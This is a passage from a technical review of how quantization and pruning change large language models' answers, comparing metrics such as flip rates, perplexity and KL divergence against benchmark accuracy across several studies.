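Other evidence supports the margin explanation. When Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B without compressing it, its GSM8K score went from 49.4% to 49.0% and 8.2% of the answers flipped. So a copy can gain correct answers without having learned anything. They also compared all six compressed copies of Llama-2-70B on MMLU. All six kept the original's answer on 84% of the questions, where the original's top margin averaged 0.73. Only one copy changed the answer on 7.7% of the questions (average margin 0.23), and two copies did so on 4.2% (0.14). Where four or more changed it, the margin was about 0.06. So quite different methods disturb many of the same questions,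 although nearly half of the affected questions changed under only one method.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) suggests that if compression mostly changes the answers a model is unsure about, a disagreement between two quantized copies of the model may indicate that a particular answer is wrong.

### Why perplexity can stay level

Gains and losses can cancel inside perplexity too, as they did in the earlier two-position example. For a longer text, let $\varepsilon_i$ be the change that compression causes in the log-probability of the correct token at position $i$. From the definition of perplexity,

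$$\ln \mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{comp}} - \ln \mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{orig}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i$$

If the changes go up as often as down, and by similar amounts, their average is close to zero even when individual changes are large. Dutta and colleagues plotted $\varepsilon_i$ for each token of Wikitext-2 in four compressed copies of Llama-2-13B and found the plots "somewhat symmetric around zero".

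They then added random noise of increasing strength to the log-probabilities of the Llama-2-13B chat model. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 throughout. At the strongest setting, the model's top choice was the correct token at 21.5% of positions, down from 61.3%, and KL divergence from the original model had risen from zero to 5.67. When asked for a one-stanza poem, the noisiest version produced remarks about a haiku collection before it wrote one.

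This experiment exaggerates the weakness. Rescaling noisy probabilities so that they add up to one again raises perplexity on average. A perplexity that stays at exactly 5.70 suggests that Dutta and colleagues did not rescale. They say themselves that they aren't sure how well such noise represents compression. Their figures for the base version of Llama-2-13B, which has a perplexity of 4.57 at 16 bits, look different:

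| Copy of Llama-2-13B | Perplexity | Rise in log-perplexity | Mean KL divergence | MMLU accuracy change (points) | MMLU answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 4.57 | 0.000 | 0.00008 | −0.04 | 0.60% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 4.61 | 0.009 | 0.006 | −0.16 | 5.10% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 4.68 | 0.024 | 0.02 | −0.30 | 9.22% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 4.72 | 0.032 | 0.03 | −1.97 | 11.74% |

In this table, log-perplexity rises by nearly as much as KL divergence. The rise in log-perplexity is the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities averaged over the tokens that came next, while KL divergence averages the same log-ratio over the tokens the original expected. When a text behaves roughly as the original predicts, the two averages agree, so perplexity rises as KL divergence grows. Perplexity also puts the four copies in the same order as their flip rates. Its weakness here is that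 a rise from 4.57 to 4.68 looks negligible, although it accompanied flips on one question in eleven.

### What matching accuracies allow

Rababah and colleagues put the comparison on a more formal footing with a two-by-two table that sorts questions by whether each model got them right. Filled in with the MMLU results of Llama-2-70B and its 4-bit bitsandbytes copy, the table looks like this:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
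|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 60.0% | 3.2% (lost) | 63.2% |
| Original wrong | 2.4% (gained) | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Total | 62.4% | 37.6% | 100% |

Accuracy checks look only at the totals. Rababah and colleagues' own measure, which they call correctness agreement, is the upper-left cell. The totals restrict this cell but don't determine it. If both models score 60% on a test of 100 questions, each has 60 right answers, and two sets of 60 can't fit into 100 questions without overlapping on at least 20. They can also overlap completely. Correctness agreement can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 60%. For accuracies $a_0$ and $a_q$,

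$$\max(0,\ a_0 + a_q - 1) \;\le\; \mathrm{CA} \;\le\; \min(a_0, a_q), \qquad \text{flip rate} = a_0 + a_q - 2\,\mathrm{CA}$$

These bounds can't show that compressed models differ much from their originals. For the two models in the table above, the real agreement is 60.0%, close to the maximum of 62.4% that the totals allow and far above the minimum of 25.6%.

Rababah and colleagues used llama.cpp to quantize Llama-3.2-3B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at levels from 8 bits down to 2, and tested them on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, where the model must work out which of two things a sentence refers to. Correctness agreement hardly changed between 8 and 4 bits. For Llama-3.2-3B on ARC, it was 57.3% at both levels, then fell to 55.2% at 3 bits and 50.2% at 2. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 67.8% at 8 bits to 65.3% at 2. Distortion of the weights also became large at 3 and 2 bits,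 and was greatest in the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to.

They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. Two models that each get half the questions right would agree on half of them by chance, so kappa measures how far the observed agreement $P_o$ exceeds the agreement $P_e$ expected from two independent models with the same accuracies:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

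Kappa is 1 when the two models are right on exactly the same questions and about zero when they agree no more often than expected by chance. For all four models at 4 bits and above, kappa was 0.64 to 0.88 on HellaSwag and 0.53 to 0.76 on ARC.

These measurements are less reliable than the algebra, because most of the change occurs between the original and the 8-bit copy, which should be the mildest step. On ARC, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.1% to 62.8% at 8 bits and then only to 62.0% at 4 bits, while Vicuna-7B rose from 59.4% to 69.9%. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, the scores of the 8-bit bitsandbytes copies rarely changed by more than a point. Something besides rounding, such as the software or the prompt format, probably differed between Rababah and colleagues' runs of the originals and of the copies.

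The ARC figures are also inconsistent. For Mistral-7B at 6 bits, the reported accuracies (80.8% and 71.0%) and agreement (68.2% of questions answered correctly by both models) imply a kappa of about 0.58, but the reported value is 0.76. The paper's headline "decision flip rate" of 31.8% comes from the same case and counts all the other questions, including those both models got wrong. Using the reported accuracies, the true flip rate is about 15%.

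Winogrande, their example of hidden flipping, has a different problem. Vicuna-7B scored 52.0% at both 16 bits and 6 bits, and 29.4% of the questions were right in both versions. But the test has two options per question, so 52% is barely better than guessing, and two independent models with that score would both be right on about 27% of the questions. The HellaSwag results are more consistent and imply flip rates of 6% to 10% for every model except Vicuna, close to what Dutta and colleagues found on other tests.

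### Earlier versions of the idea

Engineers who maintain ordinary classifiers worried about changed answers before anyone counted them in compressed language models. Retraining a classifier changes some of its predictions, and the share that changes is called predictive churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives an example much like Rababah and colleagues' bounds. If one version is 90% accurate and the next is 91% accurate, they may disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) studies the churn that arises even when engineers retrain the same design on the same data. It notes that people often have to label the disagreements by hand to compare two versions in live use. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, add that users lose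 trust when an update breaks answers that used to be right, even if accuracy has improved.

A retrained classifier is supposed to be better than the old one, so some churn is unavoidable. Nobody expects rounding to improve a model, so the original is a more natural reference for a compressed model than for a retrained one.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, applied the comparison to compressed versions of BERT, an earlier Google language model that classifies text. They defined label loyalty as the share of inputs on which the compressed model gives the same label as the original, whether or not the label is right. Probability loyalty compares the two models' full probability distributions. Much like Dutta and colleagues, they reasoned that the team that develops a model often isn't the team that runs it, and that a copy that behaves like the original is less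 likely to introduce new biases.

On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Xu and colleagues' original model scored 84.5%. An 8-bit version trained with rounding in place scored 83.4% but gave the same label as the original only 89.7% of the time. Part of that disagreement comes from the version's separate training run, not from rounding. An 8-bit copy further trained to imitate the original's probabilities scored 84.1% and gave the same label 94.0% of the time, so developers can train for faithfulness.

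One result also shows that a compressed model can differ from the original without being worse. When an attacker swapped words in the input to fool the model, the original's accuracy fell to 8.1%, while a copy simply rounded to 8 bits kept 40.2%. Further training removed this advantage.

In the oldest of these studies, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 image classifiers for each level of compression and looked for pictures on which the compressed models' most common answer differed from the original models'. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 76.7% to 72.6% and changed the most common answer on 5,136 pictures, about a tenth of the test set. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits changed it on about 2,100.

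Hooker and colleagues' results include a comparison for that last number. Storing the weights at 16 bits left accuracy almost unchanged but still changed the usual answer on 2,019 pictures. Most of the apparent effect of 8-bit quantization is therefore probably ordinary variation between sets of models. Only the heavier pruning had an effect clearly larger than that variation.

The affected pictures were hard to classify, as we would expect if their top margins were low. The original models classified only 39.8% of them correctly, against 76.8% of the whole test set. When 85 people examined a mixed sample, they found that 20% of the affected pictures had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and that the affected pictures more often showed several objects. Hooker and colleagues also found that pruning harmed some classes more than others. With half the weights removed,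 average accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 170 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the classes that got worse lost far more than the others gained.

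## The case for testing each skill separately

Flip rates, like scores, can differ widely between tasks, as they did for Llama-2-70B on trivia and mathematics. Some researchers conclude that neither a score nor a distance measured on one kind of task carries over to another. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) argues that a preserved overall score doesn't establish that individual capabilities survived, and that a model tolerating compression at one size is not enough evidence that it will at another. On this view, a developer should list the skills an application needs, such as recalling facts, doing arithmetic or keeping to a word limit, and test each one.

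### How an average hides a loss

Suppose a developer gives the same four tests to an original model and two compressed copies, with these invented results:

| Test | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 82 | 81 | 83 |
| Knowledge | 74 | 73 | 76 |
| Mathematics | 68 | 67 | 70 |
| Following instructions | 60 | 59 | 51 |
| Average | 71 | 70 | 70 |

Both copies average one point less than the original. Copy A is slightly worse at everything, while copy B is better on three tests and much worse at following instructions. A loss on one of four tests lowers the average by only a quarter of its size, and copy B's small gains on the other three offset most of that. Averaging flip rates or KL divergence over several tasks can also hide a problem confined to one task.

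Lee and colleagues made an 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-70B that averaged 78.2 on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, against 78.8 for the original, and no single test score fell by as much as a point. But on the second leaderboard, its score fell from 75.5 to 66.7 on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions that software can verify, such as a word limit, and from 16.5 to 2.8 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This leaderboard rescales scores so that guessing earns about zero. A 4-bit copy made with the same software did better on both tests. Coarser rounding shouldn't do less harm, so the 8-bit copy probably had a fault that had little to do with its precision.

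Lee and colleagues' 4-bit AWQ copy of the 405-billion-weight Llama averaged 82.2 on the first leaderboard, slightly above the 81.9 listed for the original. On IFEval, one of the six tests in the second leaderboard, it scored only 47.5, while the three other compressed copies of that model scored between 70.3 and 72.9. Those copies are the safer comparison because they didn't have time to measure the original themselves. The AWQ copy's average on the second leaderboard fell by 5 points, but the average alone wouldn't show which skill had failed. The average loss on the other five tests was 0.3 points.

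### Facts and fluency

Early concerns were about lost facts. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) suspected that perplexity missed this loss, so they assembled a set of tests called LLM-KICK in *Compressing LLMs*. They compressed Vicuna, a family of chat models built on Meta's LLaMA, with GPTQ and three pruning methods. One pruning method removed the smallest weights, and the others were Wanda and SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to the original. A compressed copy "matched" the original on a task if it lost no more than 5% of the original's performance. Vicuna-7B scored 46.7% on MMLU, so a matching copy had to score at least 44.4%.

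Perplexity barely moved until pruning had removed 45% to 60% of the weights. The tasks set much tighter limits:

| Task | Pruned copies matched up to | Quantized copies |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions, answered from memory | 20–25% of weights removed | lost about 8–10% at 8 bits |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | roughly 20–40% | 7B matched at 8 bits, 13B at 4 bits |
| Trivia questions, with documents in the prompt | about 40% (7B), 50% (13B) | 7B matched at 8 bits, 13B at 4 bits |

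The factual questions came from FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions that people had checked against a database of facts. When the prompt included documents, the model only had to find the answer in them, and heavily compressed copies still did this well. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to name the man behind the Chipmunks. Without documents, it gave the made-up name David Sarge, but with a page about the film in the prompt, it answered Dave Seville.

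News summaries also held up well, according to GPT-4's ratings, although quality fell more sharply for long articles than for short ones. On MT-Bench, where the model must rely on its own knowledge, pruned copies matched the original only up to about 25% pruning, and their text became more repetitive.

Pruning a model also worked less well than choosing a smaller one. Jaiswal and colleagues removed 46% of Vicuna-13B's weights, leaving as many as Vicuna-7B has. The three pruned versions scored 31.7%, 45.3% and 46.3% on MMLU, all below the intact 7B model's score.

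Compression would plausibly damage a model's recall of facts before its fluency. The grammar of ordinary sentences appears billions of times in the training data, and at most points in a sentence several next words would do. A fact may appear only a few times, and usually only one answer is right. A small change in the probabilities can therefore turn a right name into a wrong one while the sentence stays fluent.

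Perplexity hardly registers this because it averages over every token. Suppose one token in fifty states a fact, and compression halves the model's probability for each of those tokens but leaves the others alone. Log-perplexity then rises by

$$\frac{1}{50}\ln 2 \approx 0.014,$$

so a perplexity of 4.57 becomes 4.63.

Later evidence supports the point about rare facts. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including pruning and GPTQ, and recorded which facts survived. Capital cities that the intact model knew tended to survive longer if they appeared more often alongside their country in Dolma, an open collection of training text. The median rank correlation was 0.42, and the correlation was positive in all eight models. When the answer was a code given in the prompt, its frequency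 barely mattered (a correlation of 0.08), which fits Jaiswal and colleagues' finding about documents.

In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) studied how compression affects parametric knowledge, the knowledge a model acquires in training and keeps in its weights. They pruned the smallest 10% to 90% of the weights, in steps of 10%, or rounded weights to 8 bits (quantization). They tested BERT and similar models on LAMA, a set of statements with one masked word that the model must restore. Performance hardly fell when they pruned 10–30% of the weights, but it collapsed beyond 50%. Quantizing the attention modules, which combine information from different tokens, did less harm than quantizing the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately.

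The conclusions about facts in "The Cost of Compression" don't extend to models that write text. The paper tested Vicuna-7B and WizardLM-7B only on BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande, where a lower score doesn't show that a model has forgotten a fact.

Both 2023 studies are now mainly of historical interest because they used older models, and Namburi and colleagues also used crude compression. The 8–10% loss that Jaiswal and colleagues found at 8 bits also looks high compared with later results. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three common quantization methods on factual recall and found a modest loss, larger in the smaller models of each family. Using fewer bits did not always make recall worse, and quantization occasionally improved it.

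### Knowledge holds, reasoning falls

Newer and broader comparisons have found almost the opposite. In *UNICOMP* (2026), von Rad, Cao and Geiger compressed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and concluded that knowledge survives best, while reasoning and instruction following suffer. The table gives some of their scores. MATH-500 is a set of 500 difficult mathematics problems, and IFBench tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

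| Model and compression | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 61.4 | 76.8 | 30.2 | 28.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 61.2 | 73.3 | 22.0 | 28.3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.4 | 71.6 | 19.8 | 25.3 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 48.3 | 36.9 | 8.4 | 25.0 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 40.6 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 71.8 | 86.7 | 75.6 | 30.0 |
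| AWQ, 4-bit | 70.8 | 86.6 | 72.2 | 30.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 70.8 | 86.6 | 72.6 | 27.3 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 66.7 | 74.9 | 43.2 | 20.7 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 67.0 | 75.8 | 42.6 | 25.3 |

The GPTQ copy of Llama shows the risk of relying on one test. Its MMLU score is unchanged, but its score on a version of MMLU in 14 languages fell from 56.0% to 49.3%, and it solves a third fewer of the MATH-500 problems. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors add up over a long chain of reasoning. The evidence on instruction following is weaker. GPTQ lowered scores by about three points in both models, while AWQ did not lower them. The scores move in steps of a third of a point, which implies a test of 300 prompts, so a three-point drop would be nine prompts.

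Every knowledge test in *UNICOMP* is multiple choice, and Von Rad and colleagues measure how much a compressed copy retains by dividing its score by the original's, which gives the copy credit for lucky guesses. On MMLU, the Wanda copy of Llama retained 66% of the original's score. Guessing earns 25%, however, and the copy kept only 15.6 of the original's 36.4 points above that level, or 43%. On GSM8K, where guessing earns almost nothing, it kept 25%. Reasoning still lost more than knowledge, but correcting for guessing cuts the gap by more than half. Guessing also inflates the reasoning scores, which include a multiple-choice version of GPQA. The Wanda copy scored 23.3% there, worse than chance, but this counts as retaining 70% of the original's 33.3%.

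Part of the loss in reasoning may come from the choice of tuning text. SparseGPT and Wanda normally use a sample of web pages to determine which weights to remove. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, the SparseGPT copy of Llama scored 55% on GSM8K rather than 36.9%, and its scores on the knowledge tests did not fall. The questions came from GSM8K itself and two other benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar problems. The change made no significant difference to quantized models. Von Rad and colleagues also point out that developers have long checked their methods on multiple-choice knowledge tests, so the field may have tuned compression to preserve what those tests measure.

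### Instructions and truthfulness

Lee and colleagues also conclude that quantized models are weak at following instructions, and their evidence for this is fairly consistent. Nineteen of their twenty 4-bit copies of Llama models scored lower than the originals on IFEval, usually by 1 to 5 points. The smallest model, with one billion weights, lost 10 points with AWQ and 16 with GPTQ. Of the twelve 8-bit copies, six scored higher and six lower.

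The second conclusion, that quantized models struggle to avoid false statements, has weaker evidence. The 4-bit Llama-2-13B scored lower than the 16-bit Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, but the 13B model was already behind before compression, with 44.0 against the 7B model's 45.3, and AWQ lowered its score by only 0.3 points. Even the GPTQ version of the one-billion-weight model, whose GSM8K score fell sharply, lost just 1.9 points on TruthfulQA.

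Testing each skill separately also depends on accurate grading. When GPT-4 graded the answers on MT-Bench, the scores of Lee and colleagues' quantized models fell most in coding and in science and engineering, but rose about a point in reasoning. The researchers read the answers themselves and found that GPT-4 preferred shorter answers, which the quantized models often gave, and had marked at least one wrong answer as right. The reported gain in reasoning may therefore reflect GPT-4's grading more than the models' ability.

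Separate scores can also reveal patterns within a single skill. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 35 compressed copies of six models. Broad academic knowledge usually survived better than obscure knowledge about particular characters and people, and the gap widened under pruning. On IFEval, the copies generally kept more of their ability to obey single instructions than to obey every instruction in a request. Ning and colleagues read this as a loss of coordination, but a similar gap would appear without one. If a model obeys each of three independent instructions 90% of the time, it obeys all three 73% of the time. If compression lowers the 90% to 85%, the 73% falls to 61%, so the model keeps 94% of its ability on single instructions but only 84% on whole requests.

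### Method, compression level or test

Differences in method, compression level and tests each explain a different part of the disagreement between the studies. The method and level largely determine how much a model loses. *UNICOMP* found that removing half of the weights did far more damage than rounding to 4 bits, and Jaiswal and colleagues also found pruning worse. The loss also depends on the model. Pruning with Wanda lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 5 points and Llama's by 21.

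Differences in the tests can explain much of why facts seemed fragile in 2023 and robust in 2026. Jaiswal and colleagues asked the model to write out facts, while von Rad and colleagues asked the model to choose among options. Jaiswal and colleagues had also noticed that performance fell less steeply on MMLU, and they attributed this to the same difference. The compression method can't explain the change, because both studies pruned with SparseGPT and Wanda at overlapping levels.

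Wang and Bagci tested the explanation by asking the same questions in four formats. The model chose an answer from a list, wrote it out, put it in JSON (a strict format that other programs read), or wrote it twice in a fixed template. They corrected scores for guessing and modelled the share of ability that survives as

$$c_m \approx e^{-n_m h}$$

where $h$ is the strength of the damage and $n_m$ is the fragility of a particular task in a particular format. Compared with choosing, compression made writing the answer 1.4 times as fragile, JSON 2.1 times and the double answer 6.5 times. If a compressed model keeps 80% of its ability when it chooses from a list, these figures imply that it keeps 73% when it writes the answer, 63% in JSON and 23% when it writes the answer twice.

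Many of these failures were formatting errors. In a test where the model had to call software functions, 68% of the new errors broke the required format, and in 77% of those the function and its arguments were right. A developer might therefore recover some of the loss by having the software enforce the format. A multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal this problem.

Pruning made multi-step reasoning more fragile in Wang and Bagci's own tests, in agreement with von Rad and colleagues. The lack of answer options doesn't fully explain this, and the long chains of steps also seem to matter.

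### Whether one skill can predict another

Testing every skill takes a lot of work, and skills can be divided into smaller ones with no natural stopping point. If skills always failed in the same order, a few tests could stand in for the rest. Wang and Bagci found such an order for short answers. Within a model, the order in which tasks failed under pruning and GPTQ had a median correlation of 0.875 with the order under random damage. Tasks tended to fail later if the intact model had a large margin between the right answer and the best wrong one, as Dutta and colleagues' explanation of flips suggests.

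They then tried to predict the accuracy of compressed models. They measured each task's fragility under random damage, used four tasks to estimate how much compression had damaged a particular copy, and predicted its scores on the other twelve. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every skill declined equally. The predictions can help a developer decide what to test first, but they are too imprecise to rely on when a five-point loss matters.

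The order also has exceptions. Under GPTQ, the order in one model had almost no relation to that in another (a median correlation of 0.095). *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) looked at twelve models and found that capabilities change "unevenly and in no fixed order". It measured changes in the models' loss, not the share of right answers, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Wang and Bagci limit their claim to short answers. On long tasks such as writing code and multi-step reasoning, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their predicted place, so a developer who needs those skills still has to test them directly.

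## Do changed answers mean a worse model?

A changed answer can be a better one, so a high flip rate doesn't prove that a compressed model is bad. People who judge compressed models by their distance from the original reply that a high flip rate makes a bad model more likely. Dutta and colleagues had only mixed evidence for this, since their MT-Bench scores fell for the larger models but not reliably for the smaller ones. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026), which introduces a quantization method, makes the claim more firmly. It calls KL divergence "a reliable proxy" for damage and argues that accuracy falls so little at 4 bits that noise in the benchmarks can hide the loss. If this is right, someone choosing among several good compressed copies should take the one closest to the original.

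### Sixty-nine copies of two models

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested that advice on publicly available files. They collected 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. They also collected 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model from Mistral. The copies came from several publishers and ranged from almost 10 bits per weight to under 2.

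For each copy, they measured KL divergence from the 16-bit original on Wikipedia text. They also tested programming, mathematics, following instructions and calling software functions, and averaged the results into one score. They included MMLU in the average only for Devstral, because the Qwen model, even at 16 bits, kept explaining its choices when the test software required a single letter. Its MMLU scores were therefore a poor measure of its knowledge.

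They measured the rank correlation between distance and quality, which is −1 if the closest copy scores highest, the next closest second highest and so on, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across all copies, it was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. These strong correlations agree with the claim in *G²PTQ*.

Nikolić and colleagues then looked only at copies close to the original, in what they call the "silent zone". This zone included 17 Qwen copies with a KL divergence of at most 0.064 and 16 Devstral copies with at most 0.027. The correlation weakened to 0.00 for Qwen and −0.24 for Devstral, and the Devstral value could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Among the remaining, more heavily compressed copies, it was −0.80 for Qwen and −0.94 for Devstral. The strong overall correlation therefore comes mostly from damaged copies, which few people would pick if they had enough memory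 for a better one.

A selection of the Qwen copies shows the pattern:

| Publisher and bits per weight | KL divergence | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsloth, 6.14 | 0.008 | 72.4 |
| Unsloth, 5.16 | 0.014 | 72.8 |
| bartowski, 4.34 | 0.029 | 72.5 |
| mudler, 3.99 | 0.045 | 70.7 |
| ByteShape, 4.15 | 0.050 | 73.1 |
| ByteShape, 3.80 | 0.094 | 71.4 |
| ByteShape, 2.71 | 0.192 | 68.5 |
| ByteShape, 2.17 | 0.273 | 65.4 |

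The copy at the top of the table has the lowest KL divergence from the original and takes up about 27 GB. The 4.15-bit copy has six times that divergence, but it takes up about 18 GB and has the highest score of all 28 copies. Someone who chose by KL divergence would have used 9 GB more memory and got a slightly lower score.

Measuring distance on Wikipedia text, or averaging it over all tokens, does not explain why distance predicts quality poorly near the original. Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 variants of the measure. They replaced the mean with the median or with the 90th or 99th percentile, used three forms of perplexity and top-token agreement, gave the models longer contexts, and scored only the tokens of answers to instructions. Across all copies, the absolute correlation between each variant and quality was between 0.68 and 0.87. Near the original, no variant's correlation exceeded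 0.25. The variants put the copies in almost the same order, so they amount to far fewer than 14 separate tests.

Advice for people who quantize models at home is already cautious. One guide, *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026), describes its bands of KL values as "ranking aids, not quality verdicts". The Kaitchup, a newsletter that runs its own tests of quantized models, recommends KL divergence and perplexity for tracking trends. Nikolić and colleagues' results support that use, but when models are close to the original, even the ranking these metrics give is doubtful.

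### The amount of change and its direction

The explanation starts from the split of answer flips into gained and lost answers. Nikolić and colleagues rewrite the change in accuracy to separate how many answers changed from which way they changed. Suppose a test has $N$ questions, $V$ of them are answer flips, and a fraction $f$ of the flips are gained answers. The compressed model gains $fV$ answers and loses $(1-f)V$, so

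$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

If 20 of 200 answers flip and the gained share is 40%, the model gains 8 correct answers and loses 12. Its score changes by 20 × (0.8 − 1) / 200, a fall of 2 percentage points. If the gained share were 50%, the score would stay the same whether 20 or 100 answers flipped.

KL divergence can therefore predict the score only if it predicts both quantities, or if the gained share stays well below one half. The next table shows the rank correlation between KL divergence and each quantity.

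| KL divergence compared with | Qwen, all 28 | Qwen, nearest 17 | Devstral, all 41 | Devstral, nearest 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Number of answer flips | +0.97 | +0.94 | +0.92 | +0.55 |
| Share of flips that are gains | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.86 | −0.41 |

Copies farther from the original flip more answers. This also holds among copies close to the original, though less clearly for Devstral. In heavily compressed copies, a larger share of the flips go from right to wrong, so greater distance comes with more damage. Among copies close to the original, distance has no reliable link to the share of flips that go from wrong to right.

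Nikolić and colleagues suggest that whether changed answers mean a worse model depends on the task. In a mathematical solution, one wrong number can spoil every later step, but in programming, a model can write different code that still works. They have some support for this. For Qwen, the one near-original correlation they treat as real (−0.51) was on school mathematics problems shown as pictures, with the model writing out its reasoning first. But they ran many tests, and one correlation of that size could be due to chance.

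Their results for heavily compressed copies also vary more by skill than the averages suggest. Among the 11 such copies of Qwen, KL divergence correlated strongly with programming scores (about −0.9), but only weakly with function calling (−0.25) and almost not at all with instruction following (−0.07). A large KL divergence is a warning about the model as a whole, but it may be a poor guide to the skill a particular user needs.

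KL divergence from the original model did little to help Nikolić and colleagues predict which individual problems a compressed copy would fail. They measured it on the answers to each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, for five Qwen copies close to the original. It was only 8% to 22% higher on the problems a copy failed than on those it solved. They then paired a ByteShape copy with each of five closer copies and took the problems that exactly one of the two solved, between 163 and 190 per pair. Choosing the copy with the lower KL divergence on each problem identified the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The ByteShape copy had at least twice the average KL divergence of the other copy in every pair, so this rule probably chose the other copy on most problems. The result may mainly reflect that the ByteShape copy solved a few more of these problems.

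### How much the missing correlation proves

All four researchers work for ByteShape, which publishes quantized models, including 10 of the 28 Qwen copies and 8 of the 41 Devstral copies in the study. The company would benefit if people stopped ranking files by KL divergence. Its two Qwen copies at about 4.1 to 4.2 bits have KL divergences of 0.050 and 0.058, compared with 0.033 to 0.034 for rival copies of about the same size. Ranking by KL divergence would put ByteShape's files last in that group, although one of them has the best score in the study.

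Removing those two copies also changes the headline correlation among the near-original Qwen copies from 0.00 to about −0.27, as recalculated from the published list. That is close to the −0.24 for Devstral, whose near-original group contains no ByteShape copies. The Qwen correlation is still not significant with only 15 copies left, but two weak correlations of the same sign look more like a small real effect than like none. The published 95% confidence intervals, −0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral, allow for such an effect, and Nikolić and colleagues caution that intervals this wide don't show that the true correlation is zero.

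The result is also partly circular, because they set the boundary at a KL value below which the correlation was not significant. As a check, they defined the near-original group by quality instead, keeping every copy that scored at least 99% as high as the original. The correlations were −0.07 for 18 Qwen copies and −0.23 for 22 Devstral copies. This avoids the circularity, but copies with nearly equal scores leave little variation for KL divergence to predict. When they allowed larger quality losses, the correlation became significant again at a loss of 2% for Devstral and 2.5% for Qwen. KL divergence can apparently help distinguish copies once some of them have lost about that much quality.

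The benchmarks may not be able to detect smaller differences. Two publishers' 6.56-bit copies of Devstral have the same KL divergence, 0.0027, yet one scored 71.1 and the other 69.7. All the near-original Devstral copies scored between 69.0 and 71.1. If two such similar files can differ by 1.4 points, the scores can't reliably rank the rest, and even a perfect measure of quality would correlate weakly with them.

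The heavily compressed Qwen copies give a rough idea of how much scores fall as KL divergence rises. The worst copy had a KL divergence of 0.27 and scored nearly 7 points below the near-original average of 72.1, or about 2.5 points for each 0.1 of KL divergence. If that rate held near the original, the closest and farthest of the 17 near-original copies would differ by about 1.2 points. Scores in that group range over 2.4 points in no clear order, so an effect of this size would be easy to miss.

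The distances can also be wrong. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, understated the mean KL divergence of two 8-bit copies of a small Qwen model by 19.0% and 4.4%. The function returned negative or infinite values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens, although a true KL divergence is never negative. Nikolić and colleagues measured distance with llama.cpp's tool, so this error may not affect their results, but it is a reason to distrust small differences between the closest copies in other people's tables.

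The study therefore shows that any benefit of choosing the closest copy is small, probably about a point, and that one benchmark run can't confirm it. Distance could still matter to quality near the original.

### Baseline accuracy below 0.01

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) note in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* that most open models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the original model's benchmark scores vary by about 1% between runs. They call a compressed copy task-lossless if its scores stay within this range, because a user could not notice any loss on those tests. In practice, they require the copy to keep 99% of the original's accuracy.

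Their stricter standard, distribution-lossless, requires the probabilities themselves to be nearly identical. They measure this by the expected acceptance rate, which is one minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions, averaged over positions. A rate of 0.99 means that if the two models' random draws were matched as well as possible, the models would pick the same token 99% of the time.

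Helcig and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to the weights of several models to find out how distance from the original model affects accuracy. They measured that distance as KL divergence and tested reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, programming and the retrieval of facts from long texts. All the models kept their original accuracy while KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell first in mathematics and programming, and larger models could diverge further before losing accuracy.

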